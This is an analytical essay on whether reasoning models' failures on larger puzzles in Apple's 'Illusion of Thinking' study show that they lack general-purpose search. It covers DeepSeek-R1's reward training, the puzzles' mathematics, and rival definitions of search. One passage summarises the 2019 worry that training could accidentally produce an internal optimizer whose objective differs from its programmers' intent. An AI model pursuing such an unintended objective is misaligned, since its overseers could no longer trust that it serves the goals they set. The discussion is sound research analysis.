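# Reasoning-model collapse on larger puzzles as evidence about general-purpose search

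## The puzzles, the models and the argument

A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning (training by reward), to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. These models do much better than earlier ones on competition mathematics and programming. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested several reasoning models on four puzzles at a range of sizes. The models solved the small versions and failed almost completely on the large ones, although the rules stayed the same.

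Some readers concluded that the models have no general ability to search for solutions. Others attributed the failures to limits on output length, unsolvable puzzles, or the small errors that occur in any very long answer. Judging between these explanations takes some knowledge of how the models write and what the puzzles demand, because a model's failure does not by itself show that it cannot search.

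### How a reasoning model writes

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero, the program always takes the most probable token. Apple's main runs used 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The model cannot remove a token once the program has added it. It can write that the last step was wrong and start again, which uses more tokens, but it cannot correct a bad move in a finished list of moves.

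The first stage of training teaches a model to predict the next token of existing text. Reinforcement learning comes later, and the company DeepSeek, whose model R1 was among those in Apple's tests, published its recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The researchers began with an experimental version, R1-Zero. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts, and fixed rules scored every attempt on two things: whether the final answer was right, and whether the attempt kept its reasoning apart from its answer in the required format. The training program then compared each attempt's reward r with the rewards of the whole group:

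advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

If all 16 attempts keep to the format and four reach the right answer, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the four get an advantage of about 1.7 each and the other twelve about −0.6. Training then makes the text of the four right attempts more probable and the text of the others less probable. This method doesn't grade the intermediate steps. R1-Zero's replies still grew longer during training and came to include checks of earlier work and attempts at other approaches, while its accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek then built R1 itself with further stages of training, partly to make the reasoning readable. Rewards that a program can verify remain a common way to train reasoning, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

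DeepSeek's researchers did not write a search procedure into R1. If the model has one, training produced it, and an outsider has to infer whether it exists from the model's behavior. When a model writes out one approach, drops it and tries another, the text looks like search, but we can't tell from it how wide a range of problems the same procedure could handle.

The models write under a token budget, the maximum number of tokens allowed in one reply. Thinking tokens, which come before the final answer, count against it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, another model in Apple's study, Anthropic's *Extended thinking models* describes a strict limit on thinking and answer combined. Developers can also set a budget for thinking alone, but Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes this as a target that the model may not use in full, especially above 32,000 tokens. Apple's group allowed Claude and the DeepSeek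 models 64,000 tokens per reply. A model that uses 50,000 of them for thinking has 14,000 left to write out its moves.

Budgets matter during training too. DeepSeek capped R1-Zero's attempts at 32,768 tokens for most of its training, and both accuracy and reply length jumped when it doubled the cap. With newer models, the tester may not set a numerical budget. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cookbook*, developers using Claude Sonnet 5.5 choose an effort level, and the model determines how much thinking each request gets.

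### Four puzzles

Each of Apple's puzzles has a problem size, N, that can be increased without changing the rules. Shojaee and colleagues gave the models the rules in a prompt and asked for a complete list of moves, which a simulator then checked one by one. The solution length, which they call compositional depth, is the number of moves in the shortest solution.

**Tower of Hanoi** has three pegs and N disks of different sizes. The disks start in a pile on the left peg, largest at the bottom, and the solver has to shift the whole pile to the right peg. Only one disk may move at a time, it must come from the top of its pile, and it may never land on a smaller disk. With three disks, numbered from 1 for the smallest, seven moves are enough:

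| Move | Left peg | Middle peg | Right peg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 2 1 | | |
| 1. Disk 1 to the right | 3 2 | | 1 |
| 2. Disk 2 to the middle | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3. Disk 1 to the middle | 3 | 2 1 | |
| 4. Disk 3 to the right | | 2 1 | 3 |
| 5. Disk 1 to the left | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 6. Disk 2 to the right | 1 | | 3 2 |
| 7. Disk 1 to the right | | | 3 2 1 |

The first three moves carry the two smaller disks to the middle peg, which is the two-disk puzzle with a different destination. Move 4 shifts the largest disk to its goal. The last three moves solve the two-disk puzzle again to put the smaller disks on top of the largest. The same plan works for any number of disks, N. The upper N − 1 disks go to the spare peg, the largest disk goes to its goal, and then the N − 1 disks go on top of it. This procedure is recursive, meaning that it solves a problem by calling itself on a smaller version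 of that problem.

The solution length follows from the recursion. Let T(N) be the number of moves for N disks. One disk takes one move, so T(1) = 1. A larger pile takes two transfers of the smaller pile and one move of the largest disk:

T(N) = 2T(N − 1) + 1

Adding 1 to both sides gives T(N) + 1 = 2(T(N − 1) + 1), so T(N) + 1 doubles with each extra disk. Since it equals 2 for one disk, it equals 2^N for N disks, which gives T(N) = 2^N − 1.

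No shorter solution exists, because whenever the largest disk moves, all the others must be on the one peg that it is neither leaving nor entering. Moving them there before its first move takes at least T(N − 1) moves, and moving them onto it after its last move takes at least T(N − 1) more. Five disks need at least 31 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023. Apple's simulator also accepted longer solutions if every move was legal and the disks all ended up on the target peg.

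Someone who knows the recursion for Tower of Hanoi only has to carry out the steps and write them down, however many disks there are. Shojaee and colleagues acknowledge that standard solutions to all four puzzles are probably in the models' training data.

**Checker Jumping** starts with N red checkers at the left end of a row, N blue checkers at the right end, and one empty square between them. The goal is to swap the two colours. Red moves only right and blue only left, and a checker can either slide into the empty square next to it or jump over exactly one checker of the other colour to land in the empty square. Every solution takes (N + 1)^2 − 1 moves, which is 15 with three checkers a side and 24 with four. This is because each of the 2N checkers must travel N + 1 squares, for a total of 2N(N + 1) squares. Each red checker must pass each blue one, which is only possible by jumping, so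 there are N^2 jumps of two squares each. Slides cover the remaining 2N squares one at a time, so the total is N^2 + 2N moves, or (N + 1)^2 − 1.

Checkers can't move backward, so a bad move can make the puzzle unsolvable. With two checkers on each side, sliding one red checker to the right and then the other leaves no legal move. Tower of Hanoi has no such dead ends, because a solver can always undo the last move.

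**River Crossing** is a version of the jealous husbands puzzle. N actors and their N agents have to cross a river in a boat that holds two people when there are two or three pairs, and three people when there are more. The boat cannot cross empty. No actor may be with another actor's agent, on either bank or in the boat, unless the actor's own agent is there too. Three pairs need 11 crossings. Without the rule about agents they would need nine, because each round trip moves a net of at most one person across, so four round trips leave two people for a final crossing.

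In **Blocks World**, the solver must rearrange stacks of lettered blocks into a specified arrangement. Only the top block of a stack may move, either to an empty place or onto another stack. In Apple's version, the blocks begin in two stacks with a third place free, and must end in a single stack that alternates between the original two. With four blocks, A starts under B and C starts under D, and the goal is a single stack of D, B, C, A from the bottom up. This takes seven moves: B onto D, A to the free place, B onto A, and then D, B, C and A in turn to the place where A and B started. The solution length grows roughly in proportion to the number of blocks.

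Puzzles with the same N can therefore need very different numbers of moves. At N = 10, Tower of Hanoi needs 1,023 and Checker Jumping needs 120. Solution length measures how much a solver has to write, not how hard it is to work out what to write. The 1,023 moves follow from a three-step recipe, whereas the 11 river crossings require keeping track of who is with whom on both banks, and a solver who has never seen the puzzle may well try several dead ends first.

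### From collapse to missing search

The dispute matters beyond puzzles because, according to some arguments about advanced AI, strong problem-solving needs general-purpose search, a procedure that can find plans or solutions for a wide range of goals or problems. In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, johnswentworth (2022) gave reasons to expect that training will eventually produce such a procedure, and some predictions about goal-directed AI systems rest on the same expectation. Evidence that highly capable models lack it would count against these arguments, but how strongly is harder to say, partly because the term is imprecise. *Searching for Search*, an essay on what neural networks might learn, gives examples of algorithms that are clearly search but describes the general class as having no clear boundary.

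Most of the public argument in 2025 was about something else. InfoQ's *Apple's Illusion of Thinking Paper Explores Limits of Large Reasoning Models* quoted the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, for whom the study showed that language models are no substitute for good conventional algorithms, and the programmer Simon Willison, who found the models useful whether or not they could reliably solve Tower of Hanoi. Both could be right, and the question of search would still be open. Apple's paper doesn't settle it either: its conclusion is that the models fail to develop "generalizable reasoning capabilities", with no claim about general-purpose search as such. To get from the experiments to missing search, one has to supply some steps. The following argument is a reconstruction of them:

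1. As the puzzles grow, with the rules unchanged, the models' accuracy collapses to near zero.
2. The test itself does not produce the collapse.
3. The failure lies in finding solutions, not in execution.
4. A system with general-purpose search would not fail in this way with the resources it had.

Therefore, the models lack general-purpose search.

In premise 3, "finding" means working out a solution that the solver does not already know. "Execution" means carrying out a known procedure step by step and writing down the moves. The argument is valid because, according to the first three premises, a certain kind of failure occurred, and according to the fourth, a system with general-purpose search would not have failed that way. So a critic has to reject a premise. Rejecting one would leave the conclusion without support from these experiments, though it could still be true.

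Premise 1 can be tested by measurement, and the measurements are in *What the Apple study did and found*. Premise 2 would be false if, for example, a puzzle had no solution or the list of moves could not fit into the token budget, since even a perfect solver would then score zero. The discussion of Premise 2 is in *Output limits, unsolvable puzzles and answers in code*.

Premise 3 gets two sections because Apple's own paper attributes part of the failure to execution. A clerk copying out a correct 1,023-move solution would fail Apple's test by making a mistake at the 600th move, even though the solution had been found. *Carrying out a long solution without error* examines how much of the collapse comes from mistakes of this kind. *Finding a solution that has to be searched for* covers tasks that can't be solved by following a known recipe.

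Premise 4 is the only one about search in general, and no experiment on reasoning models can establish it alone. It depends on what the term means (*What general-purpose search is*) and on how real search programs behave when time or memory runs short (*How known search procedures fail as puzzles grow*). *Whether failure shows that search is absent* examines the inference itself, including how far a result about a handful of models from early 2025 extends to later models. *What the evidence supports* returns to the conclusion.

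## What general-purpose search is

Whether Apple's results count against general-purpose search depends on what the term covers. John Wentworth, who posts as johnswentworth, defined it as a process that takes in a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. We can judge whether the process is working by checking whether its plans would succeed. The definition doesn't require success on every problem, because no practical method could achieve that.

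Wentworth also separates planning from the rest of problem-solving, which includes gathering information, noticing that a plan needs revision, and carrying the plan out. General-purpose search therefore doesn't include what premise 3 calls execution.

### Finding a route

One of Wentworth's examples is a trip from Los Angeles to Seattle. A planner could write down thousands of complete routes and compare them. A* (pronounced "A star"), a standard route-finding algorithm, extends partial routes instead. For each city it has reached, it adds the distance already covered to an estimate of the distance left, and it continues from the city with the lowest total. The estimate is the straight-line distance to the goal. On a simplified map of six cities, with distances in rounded miles, the first step out of Los Angeles gives these totals:

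| City | Road from Los Angeles | Straight line to Seattle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacramento | 385 | 625 | 1,010 |
| San Francisco | 380 | 680 | 1,060 |
| Phoenix | 370 | 1,115 | 1,485 |

Sacramento has the lowest total, so A* continues from there and reaches Portland after 965 miles. Portland is 145 miles from Seattle in a straight line, so its total is 1,110. San Francisco's total of 1,060 is now the lowest, so A* tries that next, finds that this route reaches Portland after 1,015 miles, and keeps the shorter route through Sacramento. The road from Portland to Seattle is 175 miles, which brings the full route to 1,140. No road is shorter than a straight line, so every route through Phoenix must be at least 1,485 miles, and A* can stop without examining any of them.

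The same procedure works unchanged with a different start and destination. Wentworth calls this property retargetability and treats it as the key one. Retargetability also allows recursion. Getting from Los Angeles to Sacramento is itself a route problem, so the procedure can call itself with Sacramento as the destination.

The straight-line estimate is a heuristic, a rule of thumb that steers the search toward promising options. Heuristics tend to be specialized. Distance, for example, doesn't help with moderating an online debate. A general process therefore needs a way to generate new heuristics. The best-understood way is relaxation, which means ignoring some of the constraints, solving the easier problem that remains, and using its solution as a guide to the full problem. If we ignore the need to stay on roads, the shortest route is a straight line. Someone planning a trip to the grocery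 store can ignore everything but the calendar, find the few free slots, and then think about which store is nearby and how to get the frozen food home. Starting with the calendar also helps a busy person plan meetings and vacations, and Wentworth expects that heuristics typically depend much more on the environment than on the goal.

Relaxation also works on Apple's puzzles. Without the rule about agents, three pairs need nine trips to cross the river, so no plan under the full rules can take fewer. In Tower of Hanoi, someone who has never seen the puzzle could begin by ignoring every disk except the largest, which leaves a one-move problem. Putting the other disks back shows that they must be on the spare peg before the largest can move. Getting them there is a smaller puzzle of the same kind, and the solver can treat it in the same way. A general process could thus discover the recursion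 without having seen it before.

The definition of general-purpose search strictly requires only that a process take a broad range of inputs and return a plan. Wentworth expects the process to also use recursion and generate heuristics, because it would be too slow without such tricks.

### Enumeration, execution, recall and narrow search

Wentworth wrote his post after finding that many people pictured search as "babble and prune", which means generating candidate solutions and throwing out the bad ones. This method scales very badly, as Tower of Hanoi shows. Each position in the puzzle has at most three legal moves. Three disks take at least seven moves to solve, so there are at most 3^7, or 2,187, sequences of that length to test. Ten disks take at least 1,023 moves, and the limit rises to 3^1023, a number with 489 digits.

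Leon Lang, commenting on the post, doubted that a program can avoid babbling altogether, since even one that lists open stores has to go through a database of stores. Wentworth replied that babbling is fine once the problem is small, and that most of the work is in breaking a big problem into small ones. This seems right, and it implies that a reasoning model that writes out hardly any alternatives may be searching better than one that writes out dozens.

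Executing a known procedure is also different from general-purpose search. A person who knows the Hanoi recursion can write out the moves for ten disks without using general-purpose search, though she presumably has it, since she can presumably plan a vacation. Whether she gets the list right or loses her place halfway through is therefore not evidence about whether she has general-purpose search.

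A lookup table could hold the full solution for every number of disks from one to 20, about 2.1 million moves in total. It would answer any standard Hanoi question up to that size by recall, without search, so it would have no answer if the disks started in a different arrangement. A more capable system can combine recall and search. Wentworth counts storing the solutions to common subproblems as a trick that makes search faster, so a model that recalls a familiar solution may still be able to search for an unfamiliar one.

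A* on a road map is harder to classify. It is retargetable, since it accepts any two places on the map, but all its problems are of one kind. The same algorithm can solve Tower of Hanoi if we treat the puzzle's positions as cities and its legal moves as roads, but somebody has to make that translation and find a heuristic to replace straight-line distance. A route-finding app leaves both jobs to its programmers, so its search is narrow. A system that did both itself, across many kinds of problem, would have general-purpose search.

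### Text, network and whole system

Search could take place in the text that a model writes, in the network's computation, or in a larger system that includes other programs.

Reasoning models are generally transformers, networks that pass information upward through a fixed stack of layers to produce each token. In *Searching for Search*, NicholasKees and janus gave two reasons to doubt that a transformer could do much searching in one pass through the layers. The number of layers limits how many steps can happen in sequence, which rules out methods that work through a great many positions. A layer also can't pass information back to itself, so if a search needs to evaluate options repeatedly, training has to build the evaluating machinery several times, at different depths.

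These limits apply to a single pass. A reasoning model makes a new pass for every token and can use its earlier text as memory, so a longer text allows more steps. When a model tries a river crossing, writes that it leads nowhere and returns to an earlier position, the search (if it is one) is in the text. A model might also weigh several crossings within the network and write down only the one it chooses. The search would then not appear in the text, and researchers would have to look for it in the network, using the methods covered in *Whether failure shows that search is absent*.

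Suppose a model can run code and responds to River Crossing by writing a program that explores the possible crossings. The model has still translated the written description into positions and legal moves and chosen an algorithm. If it can do the same for timetables, delivery routes and unpublished puzzles, then the model and program together satisfy Wentworth's definition, even if the model would lose track after 20 steps without the program. Apple's researchers asked for lists of moves, so their experiments are evidence about what a model can do in its own text and computation, and the argument's conclusion is limited to that as well.

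### A definition by mechanism

Much of the debate about search in trained networks goes back to a definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues called a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it represents explicitly. They worried that training could produce such a system by accident, and that its objective might differ from the one its programmers intended.

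On this account, whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure and can't be determined from its behavior alone. For example, a bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle because its designer searched for a way to do that, but the cap itself does no searching.

Wentworth's definition is about the range of problems that a process can handle, so the two can give different verdicts on the same case:

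| Case | General-purpose search (Wentworth) | Optimizer (Hubinger and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| A* on a road map | No, only one kind of problem | Yes, it searches for the shortest route |
| Lookup table of Hanoi solutions | No | No |
| Person writing out the known Hanoi moves | Has it, but isn't using it | Is one, but isn't searching here |
| Model that writes and runs search programs | Yes for the whole system, if the range is broad | The program is one; the model may not be |

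Under the 2019 definition, no puzzle score can show whether search is present. Hubinger and colleagues expected it to be hard to tell whether a model is an optimizer, partly because the term has no general and precise definition. Under Wentworth's definition, behavior can at least count as evidence, because he defines general-purpose search by success over a wide range of problems. However, someone has to specify how wide that range must be.

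### Is the definition too wide?

Some readers thought Wentworth's definition covers too much. In a comment on the post, Oliver Sourbut gave the example of the standard formula for fitting a line to data, which accepts any set of data points and returns the best line without considering any alternatives. Sourbut would call this a powerful heuristic and reserve "search" for processes that weigh proposals. In a similar discussion under Ivan Vendrov's *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* (2022), one reader objected that the definition seems to include lookup tables and every other way of solving a problem. The reply was that it excludes methods that work for only a few problems. That rules out the Hanoi table and probably line fitting, but it depends entirely on the words "fairly broad", and nobody in these discussions said how broad a method's range of problems must be.

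*Searching for Searching for Search* (2024) attempts a better definition by comparing babble and prune with two other methods. Gradient descent, the usual way of training networks, starts from a single option and improves it in small steps. Binary search starts from all the options and discards half of them each time. To cover such different methods, the essay lists ten kinds of step that a search might include, among them generating, comparing, merging and splitting options. The resulting definition is so broad that its author calls it useless for finding search inside a network and recommends looking for individual steps instead.

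A different objection is that search and heuristics form a spectrum. In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski proposed dividing optimization into selection and control. Selection can try many options and pick the best, whereas control acts without comparing alternatives, as a thermostat does. But we could also describe the thermostat as choosing between two options, up and down. And as a search gets better heuristics, it considers fewer bad options, until at the limit it considers no bad options and looks just like control. Vendrov accepted that being "search-like" is a matter of degree.

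I think these objections are most damaging to attempts to find a search module inside a network. NicholasKees and janus ended *Searching for Search* by conceding that they did not really understand the question of whether a system is doing search. A puzzle test can avoid part of this problem by measuring how many kinds of unfamiliar problem a model can solve, and how hard those problems can be. But the objections still rule out an all-or-nothing conclusion. "The models lack general-purpose search" has to mean something like "the models can find plans for only a narrow range of problems", and showing that takes more than one kind of puzzle.

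### Does training select for search?

We should be more surprised to find search missing if training tends to produce it. Hubinger and colleagues gave two arguments that it does, at least for some tasks.

One argument concerns where the work gets done. Training can tune a model's responses to each kind of problem in advance, or it can build a search process that does the work when a problem arrives. Let P be the total optimization power available in training, measured in bits, where each bit cuts the remaining options in half. Let N be the number of kinds of problem, each of which needs its own strategy. If the model can apply x bits of search to any problem, and if it costs training f(x) bits to build that ability, then the total effort applied to each problem is

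(P − f(x)) / N + x

The first term is the tuning, which training has to divide among all N kinds of problem. The second is the search, which the model can apply in full to every problem. Suppose each bit of search takes c bits to build, so f(x) = cx. The total becomes P/N + x(1 − c/N), which grows with x only if N is greater than c. If c is 50 and there are ten kinds of problem, each bit of search takes away five bits of tuning per problem, so adding search lowers the total. With 1,000 kinds of problem, it takes away only a twentieth of a bit. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable simplifications, but it shows why a wider variety of problems would favor search.

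The other argument is that training tends to favor simpler models, and a short program that can solve any maze takes less space than a list of every turn in a long one. Hubinger and colleagues expected this effect to be strongest when tasks differ in their details but share a general structure. Even training on a single maze might produce a system that can solve all mazes, if the pressure toward short programs is strong enough. But the shortest program for a task need not be a search. For Tower of Hanoi alone, the compact alternative to storing 2.1 million moves is the three-step recursion, which involves no search.

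Vendrov replied that human programmers look for short programs because their own time is expensive and computing time is cheap. An extreme example is bogosort, a tiny program that shuffles a list until it happens to be in order, which can take practically forever. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts the parameters of a network that has a fixed amount of computation for each output, perhaps 50 steps in a row. Any computation the network uses for search is unavailable for better heuristics, so Vendrov expected training to usually produce a mass of heuristics, except on tasks such as randomized mazes, which have few regularities to exploit.

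Vendrov used "search" to mean evaluating many candidates and returning the best. Wentworth replied that search needn't be so wasteful if it can generate its own heuristics. And since solving subproblems is useful almost everywhere, a compact system would benefit from having one retargetable process that it calls repeatedly. Thane Ruthenis added in the comments that agents keep encountering situations they could not have memorized, which creates direct pressure toward generality.

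Vendrov commented under Wentworth's post that it had made him substantially more inclined to expect something like A* inside trained networks. But he thought the point about recursion applies only to networks that can feed their results back into themselves, which transformers don't do. He also still rejected the compactness argument, arguing that gradient descent favors parameters with small values, which is not the same as favoring short programs. Lucius Bushnaq replied that the two may be nearly equivalent, and the commenters did not settle the question.

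Reasoning models do feed their results back, through the text they generate. Vendrov's 50 steps would therefore be the limit for each token, and a reply of 64,000 tokens has room for vastly more. Hubinger and colleagues had already suggested that the ability to save and recall intermediate results would make learned search more likely. The case against search within a single pass is therefore considerably stronger than the case against search in the text, but this doesn't show that reinforcement learning has produced search in the text. A reward for correct answers favors search only on problems that a model can't solve more easily with a memorized method, and the training data determines how many of those problems there are.

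### What would count in a puzzle test

The best evidence for general-purpose search would be success on many kinds of unfamiliar problems, with goals that the tester can change. In a comment on Wentworth's post, Nathan Helm-Burger proposed testing whether a system can generate new heuristics for a new task or only reuses a few old ones. A tester could invent a puzzle, see whether the model finds a useful simplification, then change a rule so that it no longer works and see whether the model finds another.

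Even Tower of Hanoi allows a modest version of this. The largest of three disks could start on the left peg, the next in the middle and the smallest on the right, with the goal of getting all three onto the middle peg. The shortest solution again takes seven moves, but the memorized list fails at its first move, which takes the smallest disk from the left peg. A model that solved this would be doing more than reciting, but it might still only be adapting the recursion, so its success would be little evidence about other kinds of problems.

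A correct solution to the standard puzzle is not evidence for or against general-purpose search, because the model could have produced it by recalling the answer or executing a known procedure. A mistake partway through a long list of moves is not evidence either way if the model was following a correct procedure until then. The same is true of text full of false starts and new attempts, unless those attempts lead to solutions the model could not have known beforehand.

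A model's failure would be evidence against general-purpose search if the problem was solvable and unfamiliar, the answer was short enough to write out with little risk of a slip, and the model had plenty of tokens left to search for it. Even then, a model that fails on one kind of puzzle might still be able to search effectively on many other kinds of problem.

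## What the Apple study did and found

The evidence for Premise 1, that reasoning models collapse on larger puzzles, comes from measurements by Shojaee and colleagues. They chose puzzles because reasoning models are usually tested on mathematics and programming problems, whose solutions may be in the training data, and because those tests mostly score only the final answer.

### How the experiments worked

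The study mainly compared two pairs of models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek's R1 with V3, an ordinary language model with the same base. A difference within a pair should therefore come mostly from the thinking and, in DeepSeek's case, from the training behind it. The researchers also tested OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini. OpenAI doesn't reveal what the model writes while it thinks, so they could record only its accuracy and the number of thinking tokens it used.

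Each model attempted every problem size 25 times, so each success adds four percentage points to its score at that size. A score of zero out of 25 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 11%, since a model with that rate would fail all 25 attempts about 5% of the time. Zeros at several sizes in a row are much harder to explain by bad luck.

The prompt gave the rules and an example of a correctly formatted answer, and told the model to write a complete list of moves for every solution it considered while thinking. A program then searched the text for these lists, removed comments, converted the moves to a common format and discarded anything that didn't fit. The simulator ran the remaining moves and failed the whole answer if any move was illegal.

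The prompts for two of the puzzles, Checker Jumping and Blocks World, asked for the shortest solution, although the simulator accepted any legal one. This makes no difference in Checker Jumping, where every solution has the same length. In Blocks World, a model that followed the prompt had to solve a harder problem than the scoring required.

The prompts include full solutions to Hanoi with three disks and River Crossing with two pairs as examples, so a model could get these small puzzles right by copying.

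### Where accuracy collapsed

Shojaee and colleagues report that ordinary models did better than reasoning models on the easiest puzzles, reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, and both failed completely on the hardest.

A reasoning model spends far more tokens on each attempt, so the researchers compared the pairs at equal amounts of computation. Hongsup Shin (2025), who reviewed the study for the Austin ML Journal Club, explained the idea with round numbers. If an attempt takes 10,000 tokens with thinking and 1,000 without, the fair comparison is one attempt with thinking against ten without. For an ordinary model that succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

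1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 20% chance of solving a puzzle on each attempt, it has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. An ordinary model that is right one time in five can thus match a reasoning model that is right about nine times in ten, if something picks out the correct attempt, as Apple's simulator could. Extra attempts don't help on the hardest puzzles, where the chance of success on each attempt is zero.

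Shin objected that the researchers gave no statistical criterion for separating the regimes and seem to have drawn the boundaries from the models' own scores. The complaint is fair, because if the hardest regime is defined as wherever both models score zero, their failure there isn't a discovery. But premise 1 doesn't depend on the regimes, since it requires only that accuracy fall as N rises.

The drop in accuracy was clearest on Tower of Hanoi. The reasoning models solved more than half of the instances that take about 100 moves, or six to seven disks (63 or 127 moves), but accuracy fell quickly on larger ones. In one set of runs, R1 solved 18.2% of attempts with eight disks, and its accuracy collapsed at nine.

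The models failed River Crossing much earlier, at three pairs. Claude with thinking was nearly perfect on Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed to get three pairs across the river, which takes 11. The prompt contained a solution for two pairs, so the models failed at the first size whose answer they weren't given, and the scores don't really show an ability that declined as the puzzle grew. The models also consistently failed Checker Jumping puzzles with solutions on the order of ten moves.

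In Blocks World the decline was slower. R1 solved 44.1% of attempts with four blocks and didn't collapse until 30. (Neither 18.2% nor 44.1% is a multiple of 4%, so these runs can't have had exactly 25 scored attempts per size.)

Premise 1 therefore holds for these models, but "collapse" describes quite different accuracy curves: a steep drop after real success in Hanoi, failure almost from the start in River Crossing, and a long decline in Blocks World. Within each puzzle, longer solutions went with lower accuracy, but this relation did not hold across puzzles. The section *How known search procedures fail as puzzles grow* discusses the implications.

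### Less thinking on harder puzzles

As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models at first wrote more thinking tokens. Near the point where accuracy collapsed, they began to write fewer, although they were still well below their token limits. This surprised the researchers, because harder puzzles would seem to need more work. The drop in tokens was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude.

Token use varied widely around the averages. Shin pointed out that at a given size some failed attempts used few tokens and others used enormous numbers. An average can fall because every attempt gets somewhat shorter, or because a growing share of attempts stop early while the rest go on as long as before. Shin also complained that the researchers never said whether the models in these attempts were giving up, searching exhaustively or trying shortcuts that failed. The reasoning they later published doesn't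 answer this, since it comes from River Crossing with two pairs and Hanoi with two disks, far below the sizes at which effort declined. Possible explanations are in *Carrying out a long solution without error*.

### Where the first mistake comes

Because all-or-nothing scoring hides how far a model got, the researchers also recorded the first wrong move in each failed answer. Typical positions were:

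| Puzzle | Shortest solution | First mistake | Share of solution completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanoi, 8 disks | 255 moves | around move 50 | about 20% |
| Hanoi, 10 disks | 1,023 moves | around move 100 | about 10% |
| River Crossing, 3 pairs | 11 moves | around move 4 | about a third |

In Tower of Hanoi, the models sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with ten. The researchers considered this odd for a solver that follows an algorithm, and the puzzle's structure makes it odder than they said. To move 12 disks to the right peg, a solver must first move 11 to the middle peg, and to do that it must first move ten to the right peg. The first 1,023 moves of the shortest 12-disk solution are therefore the same as the entire shortest ten-disk solution. A model that fails at move 40 with 12 disks has made a mistake in a sequence it can write correctly with ten.

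However, the researchers reported only that this happens "sometimes". At a temperature of 1.0, two attempts at the same puzzle can go wrong at different points, so individual cases don't show that models reliably make mistakes earlier with 12 disks than with ten.

In all four puzzles, the reasoning models got further on average before their first mistake than the ordinary models did. This is evidence against Shin's reading of the accuracy curves, which was that each pair largely overlapped and thinking brought little benefit. But the reasoning models' first mistakes were more spread out, and on puzzles where every model scored zero, the ordinary models occasionally got further. Shojaee and colleagues inferred from this last result that a shortage of tokens or computation could not fully explain the failures. That seems reasonable, but an occasional better run is weak evidence about what does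 explain them.

### Supplying the algorithm

The researchers added the recursive procedure for solving Hanoi to the prompt as pseudocode, a step-by-step description in the style of a computer program. This should have helped if the models were failing because they couldn't work out a method. The researchers expected it to save the models much of their work, since finding a solution should take more computation than following one. Accuracy did not improve, and it still collapsed at about the same number of disks.

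The researchers concluded that the models have trouble carrying out steps as well as discovering a strategy. Shin called this perhaps the most important finding in the paper and regretted that the researchers had explored it so little. Shin also noticed that the researchers told the models in the prompt that they "can" use the algorithm, which left them free to ignore it. The experiment therefore measured the effect of having the algorithm available, but didn't establish that the models were following it when they went wrong. *Carrying out a long solution without error* discusses why providing the algorithm made so little difference.

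The revised paper reports the same result for Checker Jumping, but the algorithm it supplies there is of a different kind. The Hanoi pseudocode generates the correct moves directly, with no choices to make. The Checker Jumping pseudocode is a search program that goes through the board, tries each red checker to the right and each blue checker to the left, and backs up at dead ends. A model that follows it still has to explore the possible moves and keep track of the positions it has left, and may write out many dead ends before it reaches the 15 moves that solve the puzzle with three checkers a side. Failure at Hanoi with the algorithm supplied points to trouble with execution. The same trouble could explain the failure at Checker Jumping, but because the model still had to search, that result can't separate finding a solution from executing it the way the Hanoi result can.

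### Correct solutions inside the reasoning

The researchers also examined the thinking Claude wrote before it answered. They extracted each complete list of moves, ran it through the simulator, and noted how far into the thinking it appeared.

In the simpler puzzles, Claude often found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones, a pattern known as overthinking. In puzzles of medium difficulty, it tried wrong solutions first and found the correct one later. In the hardest puzzles, no correct solution appeared anywhere in its thinking. For Hanoi, the share of proposed solutions that were correct fell as the thinking went on with one to three disks, rose slightly with four to seven, and stayed near zero with eight or more.

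The method may partly explain the decline on small puzzles. When the same list of moves appeared more than once, the researchers counted only the first copy. Suppose Claude finds the shortest Hanoi solution at once, writes it out five more times to check it, and also tries one wrong list near the end. The analysis would record one correct solution early and one wrong solution late, and would leave out the five repeats of the correct one.

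In a similar published example with two disks, Claude found the three-move solution immediately and then repeated it several times, partly because the description of the goal seemed to be missing a disk. The repetition wasted tokens, but Claude didn't go on to explore wrong answers after finding the right one.

Claude's thinking counted as containing a correct solution to the ten-disk puzzle only if it listed all 1,023 moves without a mistake. A correct plan described in words, with the moves left for the final answer, would not have counted. Claude's thinking contained no correct lists for puzzles with eight or more disks, but this does not show whether Claude knew how to solve them.

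In another published example, Claude failed River Crossing with two pairs in a different way. It considered sending the first actor across with their agent and having the agent row back. It wrongly rejected this as a violation of the rules. The move is allowed because the actor is alone on the far bank and everyone on the near bank is allowed to be together. Claude later began its final answer with these same two crossings. It then sent the second pair across, which broke the rules by putting the first actor with the second agent while the first agent was on the other bank. Claude did not notice and declared the solution correct, although the prompt contained a valid solution in five crossings.

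The answer was only five moves long, so neither its length nor the token budget can explain the mistake. Claude failed to apply the rules to a position it had just written down. But this is a single example that the researchers selected, so we can't infer from it how often such mistakes caused the failures with three pairs.

### What the researchers concluded

Shojaee and colleagues generalized well beyond the four puzzles. They concluded that the models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities" and that the fall in thinking tokens suggests a "fundamental scaling limit" in how the models reason.

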